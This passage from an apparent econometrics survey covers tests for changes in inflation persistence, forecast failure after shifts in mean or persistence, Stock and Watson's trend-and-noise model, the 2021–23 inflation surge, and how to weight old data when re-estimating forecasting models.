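A test for one break can miss a change when there are two. Suppose φ is 0.3 for 40 quarters, 0.8 for the next 40 and 0.3 for the last 40, much like the rise and fall in US persistence that Cogley and Sargent estimated. If the sample is split in the middle, both halves contain the same mixture of the two values. A split at either true break date compares 0.3 with a mixture of 0.3 and 0.8, so the difference looks smaller than it is.

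Testing every combination of dates is slow. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models*, count 75,287,520 ways to place five breaks in 100 observations. The algorithm in Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, avoids this because the error of a whole partition is the sum of the errors of its segments:

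1. Choose a minimum segment length, for example 15% of the sample.
2. Fit the model to every stretch of data at least that long and store its sum of squared errors. A sample of 120 quarters has at most 7,260 stretches.
3. For each possible end date, find the single break that gives the lowest total error up to that date, using the stored sums.
4. To place two breaks, try each possible date for the last one. Add the stored error of the segment after it to the lowest one-break total up to it, and keep the date with the smallest sum.
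5. Repeat step 4 for three breaks, four breaks and so on, each time building on the previous totals.

Each extra break reduces the total error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding breaks. One approach is to test for a first break and, if there is one, test each resulting segment for another, until no test rejects. Casini and Perron warn that this can stop too early, because the first test may miss a pair of breaks that cancel out. They recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which computes the statistic for one break, two breaks and so on up to a limit such as five, and compares the largest with its own critical value. If this test rejects, the analyst can begin the sequence from one break or more instead of zero.

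Zeileis and Kleiber, in *Validating multiple structural change models*, repeated Bai and Perron's empirical examples with different software. They confirmed most of the results but could not reproduce some confidence intervals for break dates, apparently because of numerical problems.

Canarella and Miller (2016), in *Inflation Persistence and Structural Breaks*, used the method to test whether inflation targeting reduced persistence. They estimated persistence in rolling windows of monthly data from 1976 to 2013 for eleven targeting countries and the United States, then applied the Bai–Perron tests to the series of estimates. The tests found at least one break in every country, but a break coincided with the start of targeting only in Canada, Iceland, Mexico and South Korea. In the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, a break coincided with the 2008–09 financial crisis.

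Break tests on rolling estimates can easily find breaks that never happened. Consecutive windows overlap almost entirely, so the estimates, like year-on-year inflation rates, move slowly even when persistence is constant, and this movement can look like a series of breaks. A real jump in persistence also shows up in the estimates only gradually, as the window moves past it, which makes the jump hard to date. Testing the coefficients of the inflation model directly avoids both problems.

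### Switching between a stationary series and a unit root

The critical values for these tests are valid only if inflation is stationary within each regime. If it has a unit root in one of them, an analyst needs a different test. In the literature on such tests, "a change in persistence" usually means a switch between a stationary series and one with a unit root, so a fall in φ from 0.7 to 0.3 would not count.

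A test that Kim published in 2000 starts by splitting the sample at a candidate date and subtracting the average of each part. The analyst then keeps a running total of the deviations within each part. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel and the total stays small. In a series with a unit root, inflation can spend years on one side of the average and the total becomes very large. The statistic compares the two parts:

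K = [Σ(running total in part 2)² / n₂²] / [Σ(running total in part 1)² / n₁²]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations in the parts. A large K indicates a switch from stationary to unit root, and a large 1/K indicates the reverse. The analyst computes K at each candidate date and uses the largest value or some form of average. *Tests of Stationarity Against a Change in Persistence* (Taylor and Busetti, 2004) showed that a ratio test is reliable only against a change in a known direction, so analysts compute both K and 1/K.

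The original null hypothesis is that inflation is stationary throughout, so the test also rejects far too often when inflation has a unit root throughout. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2006), in *Modified tests for a change in persistence*, corrected this by multiplying the statistic by exp(−bJ), where J measures how well smooth time trends fit the series. A random walk often looks like a trend, which makes J large and shrinks the statistic. For a stationary series, J is close to zero and the statistic hardly changes. They chose the constant b so that the same critical value applies in both cases.

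Halunga, Osborn and Sensier (2007), in *Changes in the Order of Integration of US and UK Inflation*, applied the modified test to monthly data from 1955 to 2006, splitting the sample wherever they found a change. US inflation switched to a unit root in January 1973 and back in September 1982. UK inflation switched in December 1973 and back in April or December 1981, depending on whether they seasonally adjusted the data.

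These dates depend partly on judgement. In the full US sample, the largest statistic implied a switch to a unit root in July 1996, but Halunga and colleagues discarded it because it lay at the edge of the range they searched. A shift in the mean, like that of the 1970s, can also produce a large running total, so the test cannot show that shocks had permanent effects. Taylor and Busetti also found a switch back to stationarity in US inflation, but its date depended on whether they allowed the level of inflation to change at the same time.

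Zsurkis, Nicolau and Rodrigues (2019), in *A reexamination of inflation persistence dynamics in OECD countries*, a Banco de Portugal working paper, tested the null hypothesis that inflation has a unit root throughout the sample. Under their alternative, φ moves smoothly between 1 and a lower value along a cosine curve, so inflation can return to its average in some periods and drift in others. They fitted curves of six frequencies and kept the one with the strongest evidence against a unit root. Choosing the frequency this way also requires a stricter critical value.

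They used quarterly consumer prices for the G7 countries from 1955 to 2018. For year-on-year inflation, a standard unit-root test rejected a unit root at the 5% level only for Germany, while the new test also rejected it for Canada and France. The curve always starts at the lower value of φ, so they repeated the test on the data in reverse order. The reversed test rejected a unit root for every country except Japan. When they combined the two directions and adjusted the critical values, they rejected a unit root for all seven countries, although for Japan only at the 10% level.

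The new test also rejects when φ is constant and below 1, so its rejections alone don't establish the breaks in persistence that Zsurkis and colleagues infer from them. In their simulations with 250 observations and a constant φ of 0.9, it rejected 94% of the time. Better evidence for a change is that the standard test, which is more powerful when φ is constant, failed to reject for most countries while the new test rejected.

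### When the size of shocks changes

All of these tests can mistake a change in the size of shocks for a change in persistence. If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles after the break date, for example, the running totals in the second part double too, and Kim's ratio K is four times as large. Cavaliere and Taylor (2006), in *Testing for a change in persistence in the presence of non-stationary volatility*, found that such a change can make the ratio tests reject far too often.

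A Chow test can reject at the wrong rate because it uses a single error variance for the whole sample. Suppose an AR(1) has the same coefficients throughout, but shocks have variance 1 for 100 quarters and 4 for the next 20. The test uses an average variance of about 1.5 for both periods, so it greatly understates the uncertainty of the coefficients from the last 20 quarters. A nominal 5% test would then reject about 23% of the time. If the short period had the smaller shocks instead, the test would reject too rarely. An analyst testing for a change after 2021 faces the first case, a short recent period of large shocks.

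One correction is to estimate the uncertainty of the coefficients separately for each period. Casini and Perron also describe tests for a change in the coefficients that let the variance change, at the same date or a different one, and tests for a change in the variance that let the coefficients change.

Another correction, the wild bootstrap, simulates critical values that reflect the changes in volatility. The analyst fits the model under the null hypothesis of no change and keeps the error from each date. They multiply each error by a random number with mean zero and variance one, then use the results as shocks to build an artificial series from the fitted model. Large errors stay at the dates where they occurred, so the artificial series has the same pattern of volatility as the real one but no change in persistence. The analyst repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, computing the test statistic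 each time. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose test statistic is stronger evidence of a change than the statistic from the real data.

Halunga and colleagues found that US inflation's switch back to stationarity in 1982 was significant at the 1% level using the usual critical values, but its bootstrap p-value was 0.04. In UK data after 1981, the usual critical values indicated another switch to stationarity in January 1991 at the 5% level, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.15, and the researchers did not count it as a break.

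The correction does not restore the power lost when volatility changes. In simulations by Zsurkis and colleagues with 250 observations, φ rose smoothly from 0.9 to 1. The bootstrap test rejected a constant unit root 53% of the time when the shocks had constant variance, and 28% of the time when their standard deviation doubled late in the sample.

### A few breaks or continuous drift

Bai and Perron's method divides history into a few stable regimes separated by sudden breaks, while Cogley and Sargent's model lets the coefficients move a little every quarter. A forecaster has reason to discard data from before the last break under the first description, and to give older data gradually less weight under the second.

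Statistical tests seldom settle whether a change came as a break or as drift. Elliott and Müller proved that, for a wide class of persistent changes in coefficients, the best test for one kind of change is equally powerful against the others in large samples. The class includes rare large breaks, frequent small ones and smooth transitions. It excludes a single break that remains the only one as the sample grows, but their simulations showed only modest differences in power in that case. Drift should therefore also produce a significant sup-F statistic, which analysts often read as evidence of one break.

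Two possible paths for φ illustrate why. In one, φ falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.5 over 120 quarters. In the other, it is 0.65 for the first 60 quarters and 0.55 for the next 60. The average φ in each half is the same on both paths, and the paths never differ by more than about 0.05. An estimate from 60 quarters has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data contain almost no information about which path is true.

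Elliott and Müller also proposed a test that doesn't search over possible dates of change. Testing k coefficients takes only k + 1 regressions. When the change is of the kind the test was designed to detect and is not very small, other tests would need samples 15–30% larger to match its power.

Casini and Perron object that the test performs badly when breaks are large. It estimates the variance of the errors from a model without breaks, so a large break inflates the estimate, which can keep the test from detecting it. They cite work by Perron and Yamamoto in which the test's power eventually falls as the break grows, while its advantage for small breaks is modest. Sources also disagree about how to combine the statistics from different dates. According to the manual for the statistical software Stata, tests using the largest statistic have much less power than tests using an average, whereas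 Casini and Perron advise against the simple average.

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the change. Elliott and Müller accept that methods such as Bai and Perron's can find the number and dates of large breaks. If φ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 within a year or two, the data may well show that the change was abrupt. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.5, any change at all would be difficult to detect. Hu, Kasparis and Wang (2025) test for drift more directly in *Time-Varying Parameter Regressions with Stationary Persistent Data*. They estimate how fast each coefficient is changing and use those estimates to test whether it is constant. Such a test still cannot rule out a few small breaks.

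### Monitoring in real time

A forecaster needs to know whether persistence has changed recently, but the tests above are weakest at detecting recent changes. In a sample of 160 quarters, leaving out the last 15% excludes the most recent six years from the search.

Repeating an ordinary test every quarter raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst runs a 5% test each quarter as the sample grows from 5 years to 25, they will reject at least once about 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. In 1996 Chu, Stinchcombe and White showed how to raise the threshold over time so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5% however long the monitoring lasts, but the test then takes longer to detect changes that happen late.

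Another method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each quarter, the analyst computes how much more probable the latest inflation figure is under the new φ than under the old one, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. They reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

The table shows the approximate average delay between a change and the alarm, for an AR(1) with shocks of constant size. De Michelis and colleagues estimated the rise from 0.33 to 0.64 for five advanced economies from 2021.

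| Average time between false alarms | φ falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | φ rises from 0.33 to 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23 quarters | 9 quarters |
| 25 years | 40 quarters | 16 quarters |
| 50 years | 57 quarters | 21 quarters |

These delays are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows both the old and the new value of φ. Even so, an analyst who tolerated one false alarm every 25 years would on average have taken until the end of 2024 to detect a rise in φ at the start of 2021, and by then the inflation surge had subsided.

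Changing volatility makes monitoring harder still. If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles while φ stays at 0.7, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 25 years would give one roughly every two years. Dividing each forecast error by an estimate of current volatility reduces the problem, but that estimate also needs several quarters of data. An alarm in 2021 or 2022 could therefore have come from more persistent inflation, larger shocks or both.

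## How a model fitted to older data fails after a change

A forecaster who has not yet detected a change in inflation will keep using a model fitted to the years before it. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on which parameter changed, the forecast horizon, and how high inflation is when the forecast is made.

### The expected miss

Suppose a forecaster has fitted an AR(1) with average μ and persistence φ, and the true values have since become μ′ and φ′. If current inflation is y, the forecast for h quarters ahead is μ + φ^h(y − μ), while the value to expect is μ′ + φ′^h(y − μ′). Subtracting the forecast from the expected value and rearranging gives:

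expected miss = (μ′ − μ)(1 − φ′^h) + (φ′^h − φ^h)(y − μ)

A positive miss means the forecast is too low. New shocks add to the error, but they average zero and nobody could have forecast them.

The term with μ′ − μ is the forecast error from missing a change in average inflation. It does not depend on current inflation, y, so it is the same at every date, and it grows with the horizon toward the full change in the average. The term with φ′^h − φ^h is the error from missing a change in persistence. It is proportional to the gap between current inflation and the old average, so it is zero when inflation equals that average and changes sign when inflation crosses it.

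For example, suppose the fitted persistence is 0.3, the true persistence is now 0.8 and average inflation is still 2%. If inflation is 6%, the old model's forecast for four quarters ahead is 2 + 0.3⁴ × 4 = 2.03%, but the expected value is 2 + 0.8⁴ × 4 = 3.64%, so the forecast is 1.6 points too low. If inflation were 2%, the forecast would be right, and if it were 0%, the forecast would be 0.8 points too high.

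The table compares this case with a rise in the average from 2% to 4% while persistence stays at 0.3.

| Quarters ahead | Miss if persistence rises, inflation at 6% | Miss if persistence rises, inflation at 2% | Miss if the average rises, any inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0 | 2.00 |

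Higher average inflation causes a lasting forecast error, while the error from higher persistence peaks at two quarters and then fades, because inflation eventually returns to 2% whatever the value of φ.

Missing a change in persistence usually increases forecast errors less than in this example, because inflation is seldom as far from its average as 6% is from 2%. With shocks of one percentage point and a true φ of 0.8, the best possible four-quarter forecast has a mean squared error of 2.3. The model with φ = 0.3 has a mean squared error of 2.8, about a fifth higher. Missing the rise in the average has a much larger effect, increasing the mean squared error of the four-quarter forecast from 1.1 to 5.0.

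When persistence is high, a forecaster who checks only next-quarter errors could easily overlook a change in the average. If φ is 0.9 throughout and the average rises by two points, the one-quarter-ahead forecast is only 0.2 points too low, but the three-year-ahead forecast is 1.4 points too low.

### Why shifts in the mean cause most forecast failure

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that shifts in the mean cause most forecast failure, which they define as forecasts being significantly less accurate than a model's past record led its users to expect. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, divides the error of a vector autoregression into eight parts. Two are the terms of the formula above, written for several variables. The other six come from misspecifying the mean, misestimating the mean, misspecifying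 the dynamics, misestimating the dynamics, an inaccurate figure for the present, and new shocks.

Hendry then looks for the sources of error that bias forecasts in one direction on average. Errors in the dynamics multiply the deviation of the data from their mean, which averages zero, so they push some forecasts up and others down. A well-specified model with a freely estimated intercept gets the old mean right on average. A wrong starting figure can cause a run of errors, but it disappears when researchers later evaluate the forecasts with corrected data. That leaves a change in the mean as the main source of systematic failure.

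Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, reach the same conclusion for a regression on several predictors. If every coefficient changes but the mean of the forecast variable does not, forecasts become less precise but not biased. Leaving out relevant predictors does not cause forecast failure either, because the model also fits the past less well, and its forecasts are no worse than its past fit would lead one to expect. After a shift in the mean, even the exact equation for the past gives biased forecasts, because it keeps predicting a return to the old mean. In the AR(1) with φ = 0.3, if inflation settles at 4% after averaging 2%, the model forecasts 2.6% for the next quarter, and repeats that forecast every quarter until someone re-estimates it.

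*Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Castle and Hendry in Economics Observatory, describes how the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly forecast after the financial crisis of 2007–09 that productivity would return to its pre-2008 growth rate. Growth stayed lower, and a chart of the successive forecasts looks like a hedgehog's spines, all pointing the same way.

The argument also explains why tests often miss changes in persistence. Hendry simulated 120 observations of two variables, each depending on past values of both. Halfway through, three of the four coefficients changed sign while both means stayed at zero. Even a test that used the correct date of the change detected it less than 25% of the time. A model fitted to the whole sample also gave misleading estimates of how a shock to one variable affects the other, sometimes resembling the effects before the change and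 sometimes those after it.

Hendry's argument is about the average error over many dates. Changes in persistence still raise the mean squared error, which most forecast comparisons use, and within a single episode they can produce a long run of errors with the same sign. Suppose inflation starts at 6% and returns to its mean of 2% with φ = 0.8 and no new shocks, while a forecaster uses the correct mean but φ = 0.3. The next-quarter forecasts are too low by 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points in the first four quarters. From these errors alone, the forecaster could not tell whether persistence had changed or the mean had risen.

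A change in persistence can also shift mean inflation. If φ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the intercept, μ(1 − φ), stays at 1.4, the mean rises from 2% to 2.8%. This would happen if firms and workers began to pass on more of last quarter's inflation and the central bank did not respond. A central bank that always brings inflation back to its target would prevent it.

### The surge of 2021–2023

Underestimating persistence cannot explain the first forecast errors of the 2021 inflation surge. According to *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which presents a neural-network model of trend inflation, professional forecasters in the first US survey of 2021 expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, but actual inflation was 7.3%. Year-on-year inflation was only 1.4% in January 2021, below 2%, so higher persistence would have implied a slightly lower forecast. The five-point error must have come from new shocks,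 a higher mean or both.

The model in *Deep-π\** forecast inflation close to 4% at the same date. This suggests that some indicators already pointed to higher inflation, although the researchers designed the model years later, knowing there had been a surge to explain.

The same reasoning applies to the United Kingdom. Castle and Hendry note that in November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022, and it turned out to be above 9%. Even a forecaster who believed that shocks never fade would have forecast about 3%, because the latest figure available to the Bank was 3.1%.

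Persistence mattered more once inflation was high. In *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) found that International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for a large group of countries had an average error of 1.7 points in 2021 and 3.2 points in 2022, compared with −0.1 points over 2010–2019. The 2022 figure is the revision between the January and October forecasts, because final data were not yet available. Each new set of forecasts was higher than the last and implied a slower return to pre-pandemic inflation. Forecasters who started with too low a φ and gradually raised it would have produced this pattern, but so would a series of new upward shocks.

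Peneva, Rudd and Villar found in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* that the staff had significantly underestimated both the size and the persistence of the inflation surge. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that officials had assumed supply problems and unusually strong demand for goods would fade as lockdowns ended.

Forecasters could also go wrong by expecting too much persistence. In June 2022, the median projection of Federal Reserve officials was that inflation would fall back towards 2% while unemployment rose to no more than 4.1% by 2024. Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers called this "highly implausible". By the end of 2024, inflation had fallen most of the way to 2%, and unemployment was 4.1%.

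### A drifting trend and passing noise

An AR(1) has one average that shocks never change. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, used a model in which the average itself moves a little every quarter. Inflation is the sum of a trend and noise:

inflation(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + trend shock(t)

Trend shocks are permanent, noise lasts one quarter, and the variances of both can change over time. In this model, shifts in the mean are a normal part of inflation's behavior, and the variance of the trend shocks measures the typical size of those shifts.

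A forecaster sees only the sum, but can learn about the two parts from the quarterly change in inflation, which equals this quarter's trend shock plus this quarter's noise minus last quarter's noise. Its variance is σ²(trend) + 2σ²(noise). Noise that raises inflation this quarter makes the current change larger and the next one smaller, so the covariance between consecutive changes is −σ²(noise). The first autocorrelation of the change is therefore:

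−σ²(noise) / (σ²(trend) + 2σ²(noise))

If inflation is the sum of a random-walk trend and uncorrelated noise with variance 1, the first-order autocorrelation of changes in inflation is −0.33 when the variance of the trend shocks is 1 and −0.48 when it is 0.1. Without trend shocks, it would be −0.5.

The best forecast is the current estimate of the trend, and it is the same for every horizon because nobody can predict trend shocks. After each quarter the forecaster moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest inflation figure:

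new estimate = old estimate + K × (inflation − old estimate)

The weight K depends on how uncertain the old estimate is. Let P be the variance of the trend around the old estimate, including the latest trend shock. The gap between inflation and the old estimate then has variance P + σ²(noise), and the best weight is the trend's share of it, K = P/(P + σ²(noise)). After the update, the variance of the remaining uncertainty is P(1 − K), and the next trend shock adds σ²(trend). With constant variances, P settles at the value for which these effects balance. With a noise variance of 1 and a trend variance of q, this gives:

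K = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

Grassi and Proietti (2010), in *Has the Volatility of U.S. Inflation Changed and How?*, use this weight as their measure of persistence. It is 0.62 when q is 1 and 0.27 when q is 0.1. When the trend moves less, a jump in inflation is more likely to be noise, so the forecaster should respond less to it. Older quarters also get more weight, with the last four quarters receiving 98% of the total when q is 1 and 72% when q is 0.1.

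A forecaster who keeps the old weight after the trend has become less volatile will overreact to every jump in inflation. The errors have no consistent sign, so this is the kind of failure Hendry considers secondary.

### Estimates before and after 1984

Stock and Watson fitted the model separately to quarterly US GDP deflator inflation before and after the start of 1984, when the US economy was becoming less volatile. The table gives their estimates, which determine the model's autocorrelation and the weight on the latest quarter.

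| | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of trend shocks (points) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of noise (points) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| First autocorrelation of the change, measured | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| First autocorrelation of the change, implied | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Best weight on the latest quarter | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 90% interval for the largest root | 0.88–1.03 | 0.85–1.03 |

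The trend in inflation became much less volatile, while the noise hardly changed. The autocorrelations the model implies are within one standard error of the measured ones. If the estimated trend is 2% and inflation jumps to 6%, the best forecast is 4.9% using the earlier period's weight on new data and 3.4% using the later period's.

Tests support a change in the variance of the trend but not of the noise. Stock and Watson rejected equal trend variances before and after 1984 at the 0.1% level, but could not reject equal noise variances (p = 0.68). They acknowledged choosing 1984 because of what economists already knew about the US economy, so they also searched the middle 70% of the sample for a break and rejected constant variances at the 1% level.

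Whether inflation has become less persistent has long been disputed, and the answer depends on how persistence is measured. The interval for the largest root includes 1 in both periods, so that measure shows no change, but permanent shocks accounted for much less of the variation in inflation after 1984.

A split at one date cannot show whether the shocks to trend inflation shrank suddenly or gradually, so Stock and Watson also fitted a version in which the logarithm of each variance changes by a small random amount every quarter. The standard deviation of trend shocks was about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to 1970, almost 1.5 in the 1970s and early 1980s, and below 0.2 by 2004. The implied weight on the latest quarter's inflation was about 0.6 in the 1950s and 1960s, above 0.75 in the 1970s and about 0.15 by 2004. Allowing occasional large jumps in the variances made little difference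 to the estimates.

In 1977 Charles Nelson and William Schwert published a model of the same general form, fitted to monthly consumer prices from 1953 to 1971. It forecast poorly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the trend was moving much more than in its sample. It forecast very well after 1984, when the trend had steadied again. Across four price indices and four horizons, it was the most accurate of the models that did not use later data in 11 of 16 cases. By then its data were at least 13 years old, but they came from a period that resembled the new one.

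### Two meanings of "harder to forecast"

By one measure, US inflation became easier to forecast after 1983, despite the title of Stock and Watson's paper, "Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?" The typical error (root mean squared error) of an autoregression for inflation over the next four quarters fell from 1.89 percentage points for forecasts made from 1970 to 1983 to 0.62 for those made from 1984 to 2004.

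It had also become harder to improve on a simple forecasting method. Stock and Watson compared the autoregression with Phillips curves, which add a measure of economic activity such as unemployment to past inflation. They also tested the naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year, which Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian had found hard to beat. The table gives each method's mean squared error for four-quarter inflation, divided by that of the autoregression, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than the autoregression.

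| Method | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Phillips curve with capacity utilisation | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| Last year's inflation | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Trend and noise, weight fixed at 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Trend and noise, weight fixed at 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Trend and noise, refitted to the last 40 quarters | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Trend and noise, changing variances | 0.82 | 0.90 |
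| Nelson and Schwert's 1977 model | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The unemployment Phillips curve went from 12% better than the autoregression to 48% worse, even though its own typical error fell by 58%. Someone who used this model throughout would have seen steady improvement, and only a comparison with a simpler method would have led them to conclude that it had stopped working.

The trend-and-noise model accounts for both changes. For 1960–1983 it implies an error variance of 1.99 for four-quarter forecasts. Future trend shocks account for 1.57 of this, uncertainty about the current trend for 0.32 and future noise for 0.11. For 1984–2004 the total is 0.35, of which future trend shocks account for 0.13. Forecasts improved mostly because the trend moved less, not because of anything forecasters did.

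The estimates also explain why the naive forecast, which gives each of the last four quarters a weight of 0.25, improved after 1984. The best weights were about 0.73, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02 before 1984 and about 0.34, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10 afterward, which is closer to equal. With the later estimates, the naive forecast should have been only about 4% worse than the best forecast one quarter ahead, but it was 22% worse than the autoregression. The standard error of this comparison is large (0.29), so chance may account for the difference.

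The estimated variances imply that using the earlier weight after 1984 raises the mean squared error of a one-quarter forecast by about 16%, and using the later weight before 1984 raises it by about 25%. In Stock and Watson's forecasts, a fixed weight of 0.75 was 17% worse than one of 0.35 in the later period, and 0.35 was 23% worse than 0.75 in the earlier period. These differences are small compared with the fall in forecast errors, but large enough to reverse a ranking of similar models.

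After 1984, autoregressions also needed more lags of the change in inflation to reproduce the trend-and-noise forecast. Each coefficient is 1 − K times the one before. Before 1984 the coefficients were about −0.28, −0.08 and −0.02, so two lags were nearly enough. After 1984 they were −0.66, −0.43, −0.28, −0.19 and so on. Forecasters then had to choose between dropping lags that mattered and estimating many coefficients from little data, so re-estimating the autoregression on recent data did not fully solve the problem.

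The Phillips curves contain the same lags of inflation, so they had the same weakness. Economic activity had also become less variable, which left less variation to use in predicting inflation. Stock and Watson found mixed evidence on whether the effect of activity had changed. With the lag coefficients unrestricted, the estimated effect of the unemployment gap weakened from −0.37 to −0.10. When they required the coefficients to shrink as the trend-and-noise model implies, it weakened from −0.33 to −0.14. They could not reject a constant effect in any of the eight versions they tested.

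These comparisons are less conclusive than the size of some differences suggests. The standard errors for the simple methods with fixed variances in the table range from 0.12 to 0.26, so many of the figures are within one standard error of 1. Stock and Watson also used the whole sample to choose the fixed weights and to set how quickly the variances could change, which a forecaster in 1984 could not have done. They relied mainly on the tests for changing variances, which are much more decisive, and judged the improvement in forecasts to be large but imprecisely estimated.

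The results for other prices are similar. The standard deviation of trend shocks fell by two thirds to three quarters for consumer prices, the prices of all personal consumption and core consumption prices. However, the model fitted the quarterly consumer price index poorly in both periods, and more complicated versions fitted it better.

### Later evidence

Grassi and Proietti extended the data on US consumer prices to the third quarter of 2008 and compared four versions of the model, in which neither variance changes, only the trend variance changes, only the noise variance changes, or both change. The version in which only the trend variance changes had by far the strongest support, which agrees with Stock and Watson's finding that the noise variance was stable. The version in which both change fitted the data more closely but scored worse after a penalty for its extra flexibility. Its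 score is less reliable because the simulations used to estimate it had not fully converged.

Stock and Watson estimated that the trend in inflation kept becoming less volatile until 2004, while Grassi and Proietti estimated that its volatility reached a minimum around 1995 and then rose, along with persistence. Grassi and Proietti attribute the difference partly to their extra years of data and partly to their choice to estimate how quickly the variance changes instead of fixing that rate in advance. Both estimates support Stock and Watson's warning that a model with fixed parameters would fail if inflation changed again.

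The model treats each shock to inflation as either permanent or one-quarter noise. The surge after 2020 was neither, because high inflation lasted about two years and then mostly went away. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there for four quarters. With a weight of 0.34 on each new observation, the estimated trend reaches 5.3%, which is the model's forecast for every later date. If inflation instead returns to 2% with a φ of 0.8, it will be 2.7% after two more years. Raising the weight because the trend seems more volatile makes this error larger.

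*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) reports a related error. It compares forecasts based on detailed price data with those from a seasonal model that uses only past inflation. Neither method predicted the rise of 2021–22. In 2023–24 the seasonal model predicted that inflation would stay high, while the model based on detailed prices predicted a gradual decline, which was closer to what happened.

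The same study finds the reverse of the pattern that Stock and Watson found after 1984. Before 2020, the model using only past inflation was more accurate at all 24 monthly horizons. After 2020, forecasts using detailed prices were more accurate at 23 of the 24, by up to about 40% at long horizons. Forecast errors were larger after 2020, but it was easier to improve on the simple model. This evidence comes mostly from one episode, and the simple model began to do better again as inflation calmed down.

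Buiter and Rahbari (2024) argue that inflation forecasting had not clearly become worse. Citing the IMF, they note that forecast errors were 2.5 times their 2010–2019 average in 2021 and five times in 2022, but that annual changes in inflation were 2.6 and 7.1 times as large as before. A forecast of no change in inflation is wrong by the amount inflation changes, so the IMF's errors grew no faster than those of this naive method in 2021 and more slowly in 2022. Buiter and Rahbari add the obvious objection that forecasts matter little when inflation hardly moves.

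## Re-estimating a model when dependence shifts

A forecaster who believes that inflation has changed must decide how much past data to use when refitting the model. Older data make the estimates less noisy but pull them towards values that no longer hold.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose quarterly inflation varies around its average with a variance of 1 and no autocorrelation. The average was constant for 80 quarters, then shifted by δ points and has stayed there for 20 quarters. A forecaster who averages only the 20 new quarters estimates the current average with a mean squared error of 1/20 = 0.050, whatever the size of the shift. Averaging all 100 quarters reduces the variance of the estimate to 0.010, but 80% of the data are off by δ, so the mean squared error is 0.010 + 0.64δ². Keeping the old data therefore gives a smaller error for shifts below 0.25, such as 0.2 (0.036 against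 0.050), and a larger error for shifts above 0.25, such as 0.3 (0.068 against 0.050).

A better choice is to keep the old data but give them less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011) derived the weights that minimise the expected squared forecast error in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*. In this example, each old quarter should have 1/(1 + 80δ²) times the weight of a new one. For a shift of δ = 0.25, the relative weight is one sixth and the mean squared error is 0.030, compared with 0.050 if the old data are either dropped or given full weight.

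Keeping old data after a shift can be a worse mistake than dropping them when nothing has changed. The next quarter's shock contributes 1 to the mean squared forecast error in every case. Dropping the old data when nothing has changed raises the total from 1.01 to 1.05, whereas keeping them after a shift of one point raises it from 1.05 to 1.65. A forecaster who thinks large shifts are possible should therefore favour recent data.

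Autocorrelation makes old data more valuable. If inflation has a φ of 0.5, the average of any long stretch has about three times the variance it would have without autocorrelation. The mean must then shift by about 0.43 standard deviations of inflation, rather than 0.25, before dropping the old data helps.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that a forecaster should use more data from before the break if the break is small, if it happened recently, or if shocks became larger after it. They proved that using more of this data always adds bias when the predictors do not depend on past shocks, a condition that past inflation does not meet. In an autoregression, the older data can offset the downward bias of least squares in short samples.

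For example, suppose φ fell from 0.7 to 0.5 twenty quarters ago, after 80 quarters at 0.7. An estimate from the 20 new quarters is too low by about 0.125 on average, and an estimate from all 100 quarters is too high by about 0.14. The biases are similar in size, but the estimate from all 100 quarters has a far smaller variance. Its mean squared error is roughly 0.025, compared with 0.053 for the estimate from the new quarters alone, so five years after the fall the forecaster would still do better to use all the data.

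### Choosing a window

An expanding window is the best choice if the model's parameters have not changed. If they have, a rolling window limits the bias from older data, but its estimates are noisier. Its length is usually a convention, such as the 40 quarters that Stock and Watson used.

Pesaran and Timmermann proposed choosing the window by its past accuracy, a method known as cross-validation:

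1. Reserve the last 25% of the sample for testing and set a minimum window of 10% of the sample.
2. Pick a starting date. For each reserved date, fit the model to the data from the starting date up to the period before, forecast the reserved date and record the squared error.
3. Repeat this for every starting date that leaves at least the minimum window before the first reserved date.
4. Choose the starting date with the lowest average error, and use all the data from that date on to make the actual forecast.

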